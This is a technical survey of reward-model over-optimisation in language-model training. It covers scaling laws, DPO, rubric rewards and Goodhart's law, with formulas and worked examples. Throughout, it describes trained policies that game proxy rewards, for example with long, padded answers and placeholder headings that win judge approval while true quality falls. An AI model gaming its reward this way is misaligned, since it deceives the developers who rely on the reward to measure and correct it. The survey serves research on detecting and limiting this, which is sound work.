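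Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the labelers' preferences fell further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually people tended to prefer summaries with lower rewards. The summaries at a KL of 250 were long, poor and full of quirks, although they still gave the rough gist of the post.

The same kind of reward that led to bad summaries at a KL of 250 gave a clear improvement at a KL of 18, where the final policy stopped. That policy had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained with a slightly newer reward model. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

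The same problem can also occur with an automatic metric that isn't learned. Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n, with up to 2,048 draws, to select summaries by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE matched labelers' preferences on about 57% of pairs of summaries from the supervised model, but on only about 50% of pairs from the model trained with the learned reward, which is no better than guessing.

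### A reward model in place of the labelers

Having people grade enough checkpoints for a precise curve is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the ground truth.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a gold reward model to choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs generated by a policy. It trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these synthetic comparisons and held back the rest for testing. It then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty and, separately, by best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model. All scores were shifted so that the starting policy averaged zero, so a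 negative gold score is worse than the base model's average. The base model here had already learned to follow instructions through supervised fine-tuning.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. Its peak was higher with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more comparisons. Proxies of every size were little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Quadrupling the number of comparisons from 2,000 helped a great deal, but training on the same 2,000 four times made no difference.

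The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher score than the smaller policy and gained less. However, its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, so their result is weak evidence about much larger models.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward. Stiennon and colleagues also noticed this, and found that labelers judged PPO and best-of-n policies with the same average reward to be about equally good. A KL of 10 is therefore a lot of optimisation for best-of-n but not for reinforcement learning. When comparing the two methods, it makes more sense to plot the gold score against the proxy reward than against KL.

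Scores on a single prompt can jump around even when the average over many prompts is smooth. In one example from the experiment, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the proxy was a small one with 12 million parameters. With ten draws, the answer with the highest proxy reward was the correct one, a sponge, which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With 100 draws, the top answer was about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. With 30,000 draws, it was a pothole, which scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model. The pothole's gold score was higher than the sponge's, so the gold model makes mistakes too.

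### When the gains run out

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe the averages. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score is then approximately

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that depend on the reward model and on the method. Roughly speaking, $a$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted proxies of every size, and larger proxies had a smaller $b$.

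Since the starting policy scores zero, the policy becomes worse than its base where the curve comes back to zero. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is $a - 2bd$, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad d_{\text{zero}} = \frac{a}{b} = 2\,d_{\text{peak}}.$$

Doubling the distance multiplies the KL by four. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b - b\log d$, which gives

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad d_{\text{zero}} = e^{a/b} = e\,d_{\text{peak}}.$$

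The distance grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, and the KL by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. Neither ratio depends on the constants $a$ and $b$, so the position of the peak is enough to estimate where the gains will run out. The table shows the calculation for two sets of invented constants.

| | Best-of-n, $a=1$, $b=0.25$ | Reinforcement learning, $a=1$, $b=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| KL at the peak | 4 | 20 |
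| Gold score at the peak | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| KL where the score returns to zero | 16 | 148 |

For best-of-n, the formula $\mathrm{KL} = \log n - (n-1)/n$ converts these figures into numbers of draws. A KL of 4 corresponds to about 147 draws and a KL of 16 to about 24 million. Drawing 24 million answers to one prompt is impractical, so best-of-n with a reward model like this one would stay above its base. With a worse reward model, it can fall below the base at a realistic number of draws. If the gold score peaks at ten draws, the law predicts that it will return to the base model's score at about 740.

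Reinforcement learning can cover the distance much more easily, because each update starts from the policy produced by the last. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. At that rate, a run whose gold score peaks at step 200 would fall below its base model's score at about step 540. This estimate doesn't apply to runs with a strong penalty, where KL levels off.

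These formulas are fitted to data and are least reliable at the two ends of the curve. The reinforcement-learning law has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right about the first small gains. Gao and colleagues tried replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$, which fixes the slope but predicted results at higher KL much less accurately. They chose the best-of-n law using data with up to 1,000 draws (a KL of about 6), then tested it with up to 60,000 draws (a KL of about 10). The law still fit, which is good evidence for it because they had fixed the formula in advance. A KL of 16 is still well beyond anything they tested.

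They also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, so the laws can't predict the proxy gap. Most of the PPO settings were defaults, and other settings might give other curves. The two ratios are safest to use as a warning that a model past its peak but still better than its base may become worse than its base if training continues.

### Training directly on preferences

In 2024, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with direct preference optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to over-optimise. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using direct preference optimisation and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 supplied the gold score by comparing the models' summaries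 with those in the dataset.

For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL increased. When $\beta$ allowed a large KL, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest models started to over-optimise almost at once. IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation and showed little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters.

The reinforcement-learning law of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted them about equally well. Under the reinforcement-learning law, a model falls below its base at 7.4 times the KL at which its score peaks, compared with 4 times under the best-of-n law. With direct preference optimisation, the lower figure is the more cautious estimate.

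There is also no ordinary proxy curve here to compare with the gold score. The nearest equivalents are the training loss and how accurately the policy's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$, ranks the preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither had a clear relationship with the win rate among models of the same size. A developer who watches only those numbers could train well past the best checkpoint without noticing.

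### Other shapes the curve can take

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, worked out which curves are possible for best-of-n and similar methods. They ranked the base model's responses by proxy reward, so that each one has a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. If $r(u)$ is the average gold score at percentile $u$, then the expected gold score with $n$ draws is

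$$G(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n\,u^{n-1}\, du.$$

The weight $n u^{n-1}$ moves towards the top percentiles as $n$ grows. Khalaf and colleagues derive four shapes from how the gold score changes with the proxy reward at the two ends of the ranking:

| Among the lowest-ranked responses, gold | Among the highest-ranked responses, gold | As optimisation increases, the gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the proxy | Rises with the proxy | Keeps improving |
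| Rises | Falls | Improves, then declines |
| Falls | Rises | Declines, then improves |
| Falls | Falls | Declines from the start |

The third shape, called reward grokking, is a reason not to abandon a reward after one bad checkpoint. In the fourth, the independent score is highest with no optimisation.

A legal model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) looks like a case of the fourth shape. At steps 15, 30 and 45 of a 476-step run, its accuracy on 84 held-out questions was 50.0%, 44.0% and 33.3%, while the proxy reward on the training batches rose from −0.350 to −0.342 and then to −0.088. The first drop was only five questions and could be chance, but accuracy kept falling. On a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training and only four right that it had previously missed, a net loss of 43 percentage points. The proxy and the true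 reward were almost uncorrelated during training, so the model had little real improvement to make before it declined.

The reported KL at step 45 was only 0.007. If that is a per-token average, the total for a 300-token answer would be about 2, still far below the KL at which the independent score would peak for a good reward model under Gao and colleagues' laws. A small KL therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe from this kind of decline.

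Khalaf and colleagues also give a toy example that is easy to solve exactly. They set the gold score proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, so that it agrees with the proxy for most of the ranking and then drops sharply at the very top. The expected gold score is then proportional to

$$\frac{n}{(n+12)(n+13)}.$$

On a scale where the best possible response scores 1, the base model averages 0.19. The average peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 draws. Setting the expression equal to its value at $n=1$ gives $n^2 - 157n + 156 = 0$, so the gold score returns to 0.19 at 156 draws. The KL there is about 2.5 times its value at the peak, rather than the four times implied by the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted. When a reward fails more abruptly, the gains can disappear sooner.

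The gold curve can turn more than once even when the gold score is bounded, contrary to the theorem behind the four shapes. Suppose that the only good responses are those between the 89th and 91st percentiles and those in the top 0.02%. Best-of-10 picks a good response about 8% of the time, best-of-100 about 2% and best-of-10,000 about 86%, so the curve rises, falls and rises again. For best-of-n, the theorem does hold if $r(u)$ itself turns at most once, which is a reasonable assumption for many reward models but not guaranteed.

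The same formula can also give an early warning. At $n = 1$, the slope of $G$ is

$$G'(1) = \int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + \log u)\, du,$$

and everything in it comes from the base model's own responses. If the slope is negative, even a little selection by this reward will make the answers worse. Estimating it takes one batch of responses with both scores and no training at all. The result applies strictly to best-of-n, but it would be a bad sign for reinforcement learning with the same reward.

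### Rubrics and two judges

*Rubric Dropout* applied the checkpoint method to rubric rewards, then tested a change to the reward meant to delay the decline. Its largest model was Qwen3-8B, trained with GRPO in two separate experiments. One used medical prompts for training and the 1,000 HealthBench-Hard prompts for testing, and the other used science prompts for training and 368 new questions from the ResearchQA benchmark for testing. The training judge was GPT-4o mini. Every 20 steps, it and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another company that costs 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to the test prompts.

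In the medical run, the proxy and gold scores rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept climbing to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. The gold score fell further in the science run, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Both declines are measured from the peak, so they establish over-optimisation but not that either model ended up worse than its starting model.

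When the judges disagreed, the training judge had almost always accepted an answer that the gold judge rejected. At step 600 of the medical run, this happened for 41.5% of all criteria, and the reverse happened for only 2.5%. Overall, the training judge accepted 87.7% of the criteria and the gold judge 48.7%. In the science run, the reverse happened for 0.1%. Late science answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them hit the length limit. Some of the fall in that run may therefore come from answers being cut off, although padding presumably made them so long.

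The proposed change was to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step. The reward is still the weighted share of criteria met, but calculated only from the criteria that remain.

GRPO compares the 16 responses to a prompt with one another, so they are all scored on the same reduced rubric, which always keeps at least three criteria. Reducing the rubric is meant to keep a trick that satisfies one generic criterion, such as a tidy layout, from earning its reward every time. The test scores always use the full rubric.

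| Share of criteria left out | Medical: peak gold score | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak gold score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Leaving out some of the rubric's criteria hardly changed the peak gold score or the reward on the training prompts, but it slowed the decline after the peak. In the science experiment, the gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half of the criteria left out, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. The ordering was the same in longer runs that made two passes through the data. Leaving out 60% of the medical criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good.

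Random omission works less well when several criteria in a rubric test the same thing. If three criteria overlap in this way and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. A second version of the method therefore groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or omits each group as a whole. The paper reports that this raised the average gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the model and the subject.

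The smaller gains are uncertain because almost every figure comes from a single training run. *Rubric Dropout* repeated only one set-up, a medical model with 4 billion parameters. With half of the criteria left out, one run averaged 26.2%, which is 3 points above the 23.2% from the run with the full rubric, but the other averaged 23.1%, which is no gain. The grouped version's reported advantage of 2.8 points comes from comparing the later run of each kind, and in the earlier pair the grouped version was 1.1 points behind. The 7-point gain for the larger science model is the most convincing result because it is more than twice the spread between the two medical runs with half of the criteria, but it also needs more seeds.

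## Why a mostly accurate reward can still lead below the starting point

A reward model can rank nearly every pair of a base model's answers correctly, and training against it can still make the language model worse. The reward model's accuracy is an average over the answers that the base model usually gives, but training moves the language model towards the highest-scoring answers, which the base model may almost never have given.

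### A rare answer with a high score

Suppose a base model responds to a prompt in one of three ways, and we know the true value of each response.

| Response | Base probability | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 9.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 4 | −2 |

Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy multiplies each base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $\beta = 1$ the three weights are 0.9, 0.099 × 2.72 ≈ 0.269 and 0.001 × 54.6 ≈ 0.055, which add up to 1.224. Good answers therefore make up 22% of responses and exploits 4.5%, and the average true value is 0.220 − 2 × 0.045 ≈ 0.131. The same calculation for other values of $\beta$ gives:

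| | Good answers | Exploits | Average proxy reward | Average true value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.103 | 0.097 | 0 |
| $\beta = 2$ | 15.2% | 0.7% | 0.180 | 0.139 | 0.02 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 22.0% | 4.5% | 0.398 | 0.131 | 0.20 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 15.9% | 64.6% | 2.744 | −1.134 | 3.96 |

As $\beta$ decreases, the true value peaks at about 0.150 near $\beta = 1.3$, then drops below the base model's at about $\beta = 0.89$, when only 7% of responses are exploits. At first the policy gains mostly from good answers, because the base model produces 99 times as many good answers as exploits. But an exploit scores three points more than a good answer, so the ratio of exploits to good answers grows by a factor of $e^{3/\beta}$, which is 20 at $\beta = 1$ and 403 at $\beta = 0.5$.

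This reward would do very well on an ordinary test. Among pairs of base-model responses in which one is truly better, it scores the better one higher 98.9% of the time. Its average error is only 0.006, and a sample of 100 responses has a 90% chance of containing no exploit. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, even a sample of 1,000 would have only a 0.1% chance of containing it. The optimal policy at $\beta = 0.25$ would still choose it for 58% of responses, because that policy multiplies each response's base-model probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

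*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves a general version of this. It measures harm by regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with the best possible policy. For a fixed data distribution, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, however low, some data distributions allow high regret, even with a penalty for moving away from the base policy. In the example, the one-in-a-million exploit would be harmless at $\beta = 0.5$, where it makes up 0.2% of responses, but not at $\beta = 0.25$, where the same reward is optimised more strongly.

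The harm an exploit does depends on its lead in proxy reward as well as its rarity, and an exploit with a narrow lead does little harm until the penalty almost disappears. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with two common outputs, whose true acceptability is 0.9 and 0.6, and a rare one with acceptability 0.4 and base probability 2%. The rare output has the highest proxy reward, at 0.64 against 0.62 for the best output. By the same formula, acceptability rises from 0.74 under the base model to 0.85 at $\beta = 0.02$, because the proxy clearly separates the two common outputs. It falls to 0.55 only when $\beta$ is reduced to 0.005.

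Such an error can come from a single unlucky comparison. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) gives an example in which one answer has a true reward of 1 and two others have 0. The data compare the good answer with one poor answer 1,000 times and with the other only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rarely compared answer has a 0.27 probability of winning its one comparison. If it wins, the loss keeps falling as its score rises, so a reward model that fits the data completely scores it infinitely higher than the good answer. Real reward models stop training long before that, but the example shows how an answer that is rare in the comparisons can end up with a very high score.

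### The four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

| Form | Why the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors in the score | Choosing basketball players by height alone |
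| Extremal | High scores occur in conditions where the usual relationship no longer holds | A wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for |
| Causal | Someone raises the score by a route that doesn't affect the goal | A teacher who changes students' grades |
| Adversarial | Another agent, with its own aims, exploits the choice of measure | People who breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

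If careful answers tend to contain more citations, a reward model may learn to score citations highly, and the policy can then add citations without taking any more care. This would be a causal failure, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats as behaving much like a regressional one. The paper leaves out adversarial failures because its policies, which had at most 6 billion parameters, were too weak to manipulate a reward strategically. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that can, so their results are weaker evidence about today's most capable models.

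### Noise that only disappoints

The regressional form has a simple mathematical model. Let the proxy be $\hat R = R + \varepsilon$, where the true value $R$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances $\sigma_R^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. For two jointly normal variables, the expected value of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known one. The noise is independent of $R$, so the covariance of $R$ and $\hat R$ is just $\sigma_R^2$, and

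$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \hat R = x] = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\, x.$$

If the noise varies as much as the true value, the slope is one half. Answers that score 2 then have an average true value of 1, and answers that score 4 have an average true value of 2. The proxy therefore overstates the true value by more as scores rise. But the slope is always positive, so a higher proxy reward still means a higher expected true value.

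The same is true of the KL-penalised optimum. Multiplying a normal distribution by $e^{\hat R/\beta}$ shifts the average of $\hat R$ by its variance over $\beta$ and the average of $R$ by the covariance over $\beta$. Writing $K$ for the KL divergence, the results are

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R] = \frac{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\beta}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\beta}, \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

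With both variances equal to 1, a KL of 1 gives a proxy reward of 2 and a true value of 1, and a KL of 4 gives 4 and 2. The gap between proxy reward and true value doubles from 1 to 2, but the answers keep improving. The true value grows with the square root of the KL, as it does in the linear part of the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted. They attribute the shortfall in that part to regressional error. Their gold scores eventually fell, so at least one of the model's assumptions must have failed.

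The least plausible of these assumptions is that the proxy's error is independent of an answer's true value. When it isn't, even a reward with no systematic bias can take a model below its starting point. Suppose that half of a base model's answers are worth 1 and half are worth −1, so the average is 0. The proxy is right on average for both kinds and its noise is normal, but the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on good answers and 2 on bad ones, perhaps because bad answers are more varied. Keeping only answers with a proxy score of at least 1 raises the average true value to 0.52. With a threshold of 3 the average is 0 again, and with a threshold of 5 it is −0.95, because almost every answer that scores that high is a bad one with a large positive error.

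### Outside the reward model's training data

A reward model can also fail because the policy moves to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Suppose an answer with $k$ worked examples is worth $8k - k^2$, so that a few examples help and too many make the answer tedious. The training comparisons cover only answers with zero, one or two examples, worth 0, 7 and 12. A straight line with a slope of 6 fits these values well and ranks all three correctly. It predicts about 54 for an answer with nine examples, whose true value is −9. As a policy that follows this reward adds examples, its answers improve up to four examples, then get worse, and beyond eight are worse than an answer with none.

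Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, because a rule that was adequate on the observed range is too simple beyond it. They distinguish it from a change of regime, in which the reward model learned the correct rule for ordinary answers but a different rule applies to extreme ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, and notes that the latter is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply. More test pairs from the base model would not help, since they would contain no answers with nine examples either.

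Gao and colleagues expected extremal failure to be the main reason their gold scores fell. The scores fell more slowly with larger reward models, which fits the idea that larger models extrapolate better. The experiment did not separate this explanation from noise that depends on quality, and both can produce the same curve.

### Extreme errors under a KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked when a KL penalty gives no protection against errors in the reward. They write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

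$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

For a proxy with such a tail, they prove that some policy can reach any average reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. The policy behaves almost exactly like the base model but very occasionally gives a response with an enormous score. For example, suppose the error $X$ in the base model's reward satisfies $P(X > x) = x^{-3}$ for $x$ above 1. The probability of an error above one million is then $10^{-18}$. Raising that probability to one in 10,000 adds about 150 to the average reward, since errors above the threshold average 1.5 million, and gives a KL of about 0.003. If the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL could raise the average by no more than 0.08.

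If the true value has light tails, it can't change much at such a small KL, so the policy ends up about as good as its base, despite a huge proxy reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish this weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form applies.

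The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. It also doesn't apply to a bounded reward, such as a rubric score between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of real reward models and found little sign of them. The Starling 7B reward model's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, though its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high rewards, but the best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

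For light-tailed errors, by contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, provided that the error is independent of the true value and the true value has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues' gold scores did not keep growing, and Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that error and quality are dependent, as in the example where scores are noisier for bad answers. They add that a proxy can be right on average at every level of quality and still not guarantee this growth.

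### Omitted features

Besides wrongly scoring what it is meant to measure, a reward can leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with several attributes that people value, all limited by a shared resource, and a proxy that includes only some of them. Utility, the proxy and resource use all increase strictly with each attribute they depend on. If optimisation of the proxy settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the optimiser could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resource to raise one that the proxy includes.

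Their example is a recommendation system whose four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the optimiser shifts resources evenly towards those two, utility first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement each reach 7.07 and the other two reach their minimum of zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, even though utility ends below its starting value.

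Reaching the minimum doesn't always lower utility so much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy can push utility below any chosen level if and only if the feasible states above each level of utility form a closed and bounded set. This condition roughly means that no amount of one attribute can make up for an unlimited loss of another.

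For language models, the proof's crucial assumption is that the qualities of an answer compete for a shared resource. When answers have a length limit, for example, a rubric that rewards coverage may lead the policy to sacrifice clarity. If the policy can improve the rewarded qualities without giving up the others, leaving those others out of the reward does no harm. The proof also assumes that the optimiser continues until it can gain no more, which few training runs do.

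### What a correlation can guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues, whose definition of reward hacking requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the base policy, also worked out how much protection that correlation gives. Take both rewards, subtract the base policy's averages and divide by its standard deviations, and call the results $p$ for the proxy and $t$ for the true reward. If their correlation is $r$, then

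$$p = r\,t + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;z,$$

where $z$ is the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward, with mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Averaging over the new policy splits its proxy gain into $r$ times the true gain and $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the gain in $z$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain in $z$ is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2 = \sum_y \pi(y)^2/\pi_0(y) - 1$ is another measure of distance from the base policy. Rearranging gives their bound:

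$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

In the three-response example, the correlation is 0.82. The table converts the bound back to the original units.

| | Proxy gain (standard deviations) | $\chi^2$ | Lowest possible change in true value | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 2$ | 0.24 | 0.07 | +0.033 | +0.042 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.91 | 2.08 | +0.033 | +0.034 |
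| $\beta = 0.5$ | 8.17 | 417 | −1.32 | −1.23 |

The bound correctly guarantees that the two milder policies are better than the base, but it guarantees nothing about the third. The $\chi^2$ distance grows much faster than KL when a once-rare response becomes more likely. Between $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it increases 200-fold, while KL increases 20-fold.

$r$ is hard to estimate. If a sample of base-model responses contains no exploit, the two rewards agree on every response in it and the measured correlation is exactly 1. The bound then wrongly implies that all of the proxy gain is real, however far the policy moves. This would happen with 37% of samples of 1,000 responses. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) considers every true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy and optimises for the worst of them. This is more cautious,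 but it still needs a reliable value for the correlation.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the policy scored slightly higher than its base when trained with the best penalty strength. The median score was 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a $\chi^2$ penalty, compared with 16.37 for the base policy. The researchers compared penalty strengths using the larger reward model that stood in for the true reward. A developer would need some independent score to do the same. The researchers did not train a language model directly on the larger reward model because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

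### Distance from the base model

These results might suggest that moving away from the base model is what does the damage. Wahi shows what a limit on distance does guarantee. Suppose that the error of the proxy, its score minus the true value, always lies in an interval of width $M$. The change in average error between two policies is at most $M$ times the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability they give to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence $d$. Therefore

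$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{d/2},$$

where $g$ is the proxy gap. If the proxy reward rises by more than the right-hand side, the true value must have risen as well. The guarantee is often too loose to be useful. In the three-response example $M$ is 6, and at $\beta = 1$ the bound allows the gap to grow by 1.88 when it actually grows by 0.26.

A limit on the possible harm at a given distance doesn't mean that a policy further away is worse. Wahi gives a counterexample with three equally likely outputs, all with a true reward of 0, and a proxy that wrongly gives the second output 1. A policy with probabilities 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 has a KL of 0.280 and a proxy gap of 0.15, smaller than the base model's gap of one third. A policy with probabilities 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 has a KL of 0.013 and a gap of 0.40. The counterexample concerns only the gap, since the true reward is constant and neither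 policy is worse than the base.

In the three-response example, whether the true value rises or falls depends more on which responses gain probability than on how far the policy moves from the base model. A policy that always gives the good answer has a KL of 2.3 and a true value of 1, the highest possible. A policy that moves 4.9 percentage points of probability from ordinary answers to the exploit has a KL of only 0.15, but this lowers the true value from 0.097 to just below zero. Both policies have a higher proxy reward than the base model.

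The effect of optimisation also depends on how common the exploit already is in the base model's outputs. In another of Wahi's examples, the base model gives a worthless output half of the time and the best output, worth 0.9, 16% of the time. One proxy overrates the worthless output so much that it scores highest. A policy that always gives the worthless output has a KL of 0.69 from the base model, compared with 1.83 for one that always gives the best output. Optimising this proxy makes the model worse from the start. With a different proxy, whose main errors are on two rare outputs, best-of-n first raises the true value from 0.31 to 0.68 as n increases, and only later lowers it towards 0.10.

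Distance is still useful for comparing checkpoints from one training run, where the policy tends to continue in the same direction. The amount of preference data then affects how far it can usefully go. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* models true rewards as independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons (a different $M$ from the one above), a KL budget of $K$, and a share $p$ of all possible responses relevant to a given prompt, the gain over the base is at most roughly

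$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}.$$

Ten times as many comparisons therefore support only about 2.3 more units of KL. Beyond the supported KL, the data contain no more information about which answers are better, and moving the model further from its base risks following errors in the reward. The square-root-logarithmic form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. The theorem limits the possible gain but doesn't predict where a decline begins.

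### From the ideal optimum to actual training

Nearly all of these theorems describe an exact optimum or every policy within some limit. Only the runs by Gao, Laidlaw and their colleagues involved reinforcement learning on a language model, where the outcome also depends on what the policy samples and when training stops. Training can't reinforce an exploit that the policy never samples. A run that samples 500,000 responses has about a 40% chance of producing a one-in-a-million exploit at least once if the exploit's probability stays fixed. In practice, that probability may well rise during training, because rewarding similar but milder answers can increase it.

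In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that learning is slow when a reward gives similar scores to the answers that a policy usually produces. They measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses. As the variance shrinks, the time needed for any fixed improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward can rank everything correctly and still have almost no variance, as with scores of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502.

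To test this, they trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, against several rewards, using ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the ground truth. They varied what share of each reward model's training comparisons came from Pythia's own answers rather than from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers. They also made a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by squeezing the ground-truth scores closer together without changing their order.

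| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward with low variance improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, variance correlated with the gain in true reward at 0.83, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated with it at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of rewards, one of which was built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, so they don't show that accuracy is unimportant. With longer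 training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell.

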